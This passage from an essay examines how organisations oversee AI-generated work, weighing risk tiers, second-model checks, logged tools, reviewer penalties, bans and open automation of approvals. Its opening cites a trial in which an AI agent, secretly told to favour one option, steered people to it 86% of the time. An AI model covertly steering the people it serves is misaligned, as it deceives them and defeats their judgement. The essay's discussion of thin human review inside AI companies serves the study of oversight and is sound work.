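Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and add an independent check for high-risk ones. That seems reasonable, but people may not think for themselves just because a decision is important. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They suggest planting flawed proposals among a company's most important decisions and counting how many the people in charge reject.

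A second model from another developer can catch more faults, but how many more depends on the pair. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. That is encouraging, but combining their findings also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. The measurements of shared errors described earlier are less encouraging. Adding a second model also doesn't show whether a person looked at the work.

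A permitted AI tool that keeps logs would at least show what reviewers asked it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects turned up later. With such records, a company could compare the defects that got past people working alone, people with AI help, and AI alone. It would have to compare similar work, because people probably get the harder cases. This is a proposal, so it doesn't tell us whether reviewers would switch from a private tool to the logged one. They are more likely to switch if the logged tool is better and honest use doesn't get them into trouble.

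Organisations can also penalize people for signing bad work, without having to prove who did the check. In theory, penalties give reviewers a reason to read, and the laboratory experiments on inspection suggest that incentives for inspectors can reduce wrongdoing. Evidence from the courts is weaker. Naito notes that courts have issued a growing number of decisions about invented cases since a lawyer filed a brief containing them in Mata v. Avianca. In one dispute, non-existent cases got past both the lawyer and the trial judge, and the order relying on them stood until an appeal. The risk of public embarrassment has clearly not ended such mistakes, but AI use has also grown, and we don't know how many mistakes there would have been without that risk.

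Reviewers who are penalized only for missed faults can protect themselves by blocking sound work. Many faults also surface late or never, so penalties depend partly on luck. Planting faults would reduce the role of luck, but the airport data suggest that judging one person fairly takes hundreds of them. In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold get more training, which is a better response to an uncertain score than a fine.

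### Ban, permit or automate

Banning AI from reviews makes most sense when the organisation wants people's own judgement, as with labels meant to record human preferences. It also suits confidential material. If reviewers comply, their verdicts are independent of the AI's, and the organisation can run a model separately and compare the results. The main weakness is that compliance is hard to verify, as ICML found. A ban also takes a useful tool away only from the people who obey it.

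Permitting limited AI use lets careful reviewers get help with an unfamiliar method or with their English, and gives them less reason to hide it. In the best case, they form a view, consult a logged tool, and record what changed their mind. But the line between help and delegation depends on what the reviewer was thinking, and asking a model to explain a proof can easily turn into asking whether the proof is right. Many reviewers at ICML crossed that line under the permissive policy.

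The remaining option is to automate the check openly, so that nobody mistakes a machine's decision for a person's, and to use people's time where it adds more. Anthropic has partly done this by making automated approval the default in Claude Code. The people who used to approve everything could examine random samples of what the AI passed, look for omissions, or investigate cases where two models disagree.

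*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, gives some support for having people review cases the AI has not flagged. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27. Reviewing unflagged cases still helped because there were some errors the AI could not detect at all. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown.

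An organisation needs to know more than the AI's accuracy to judge how much human effort it can move to other work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. One possible reason is that the second system was better at signalling which cases it might have got wrong.

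The main weakness of open automation is that the human effort may disappear instead of moving elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside leading AI companies. They also note that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that handled 50 a week would take about two years to clear them, although it could presumably speed up in an emergency. An organisation that automates its approvals should therefore set aside hours for human checks in advance, and keep planting faults that its AI misses to see whether those checks catch them.
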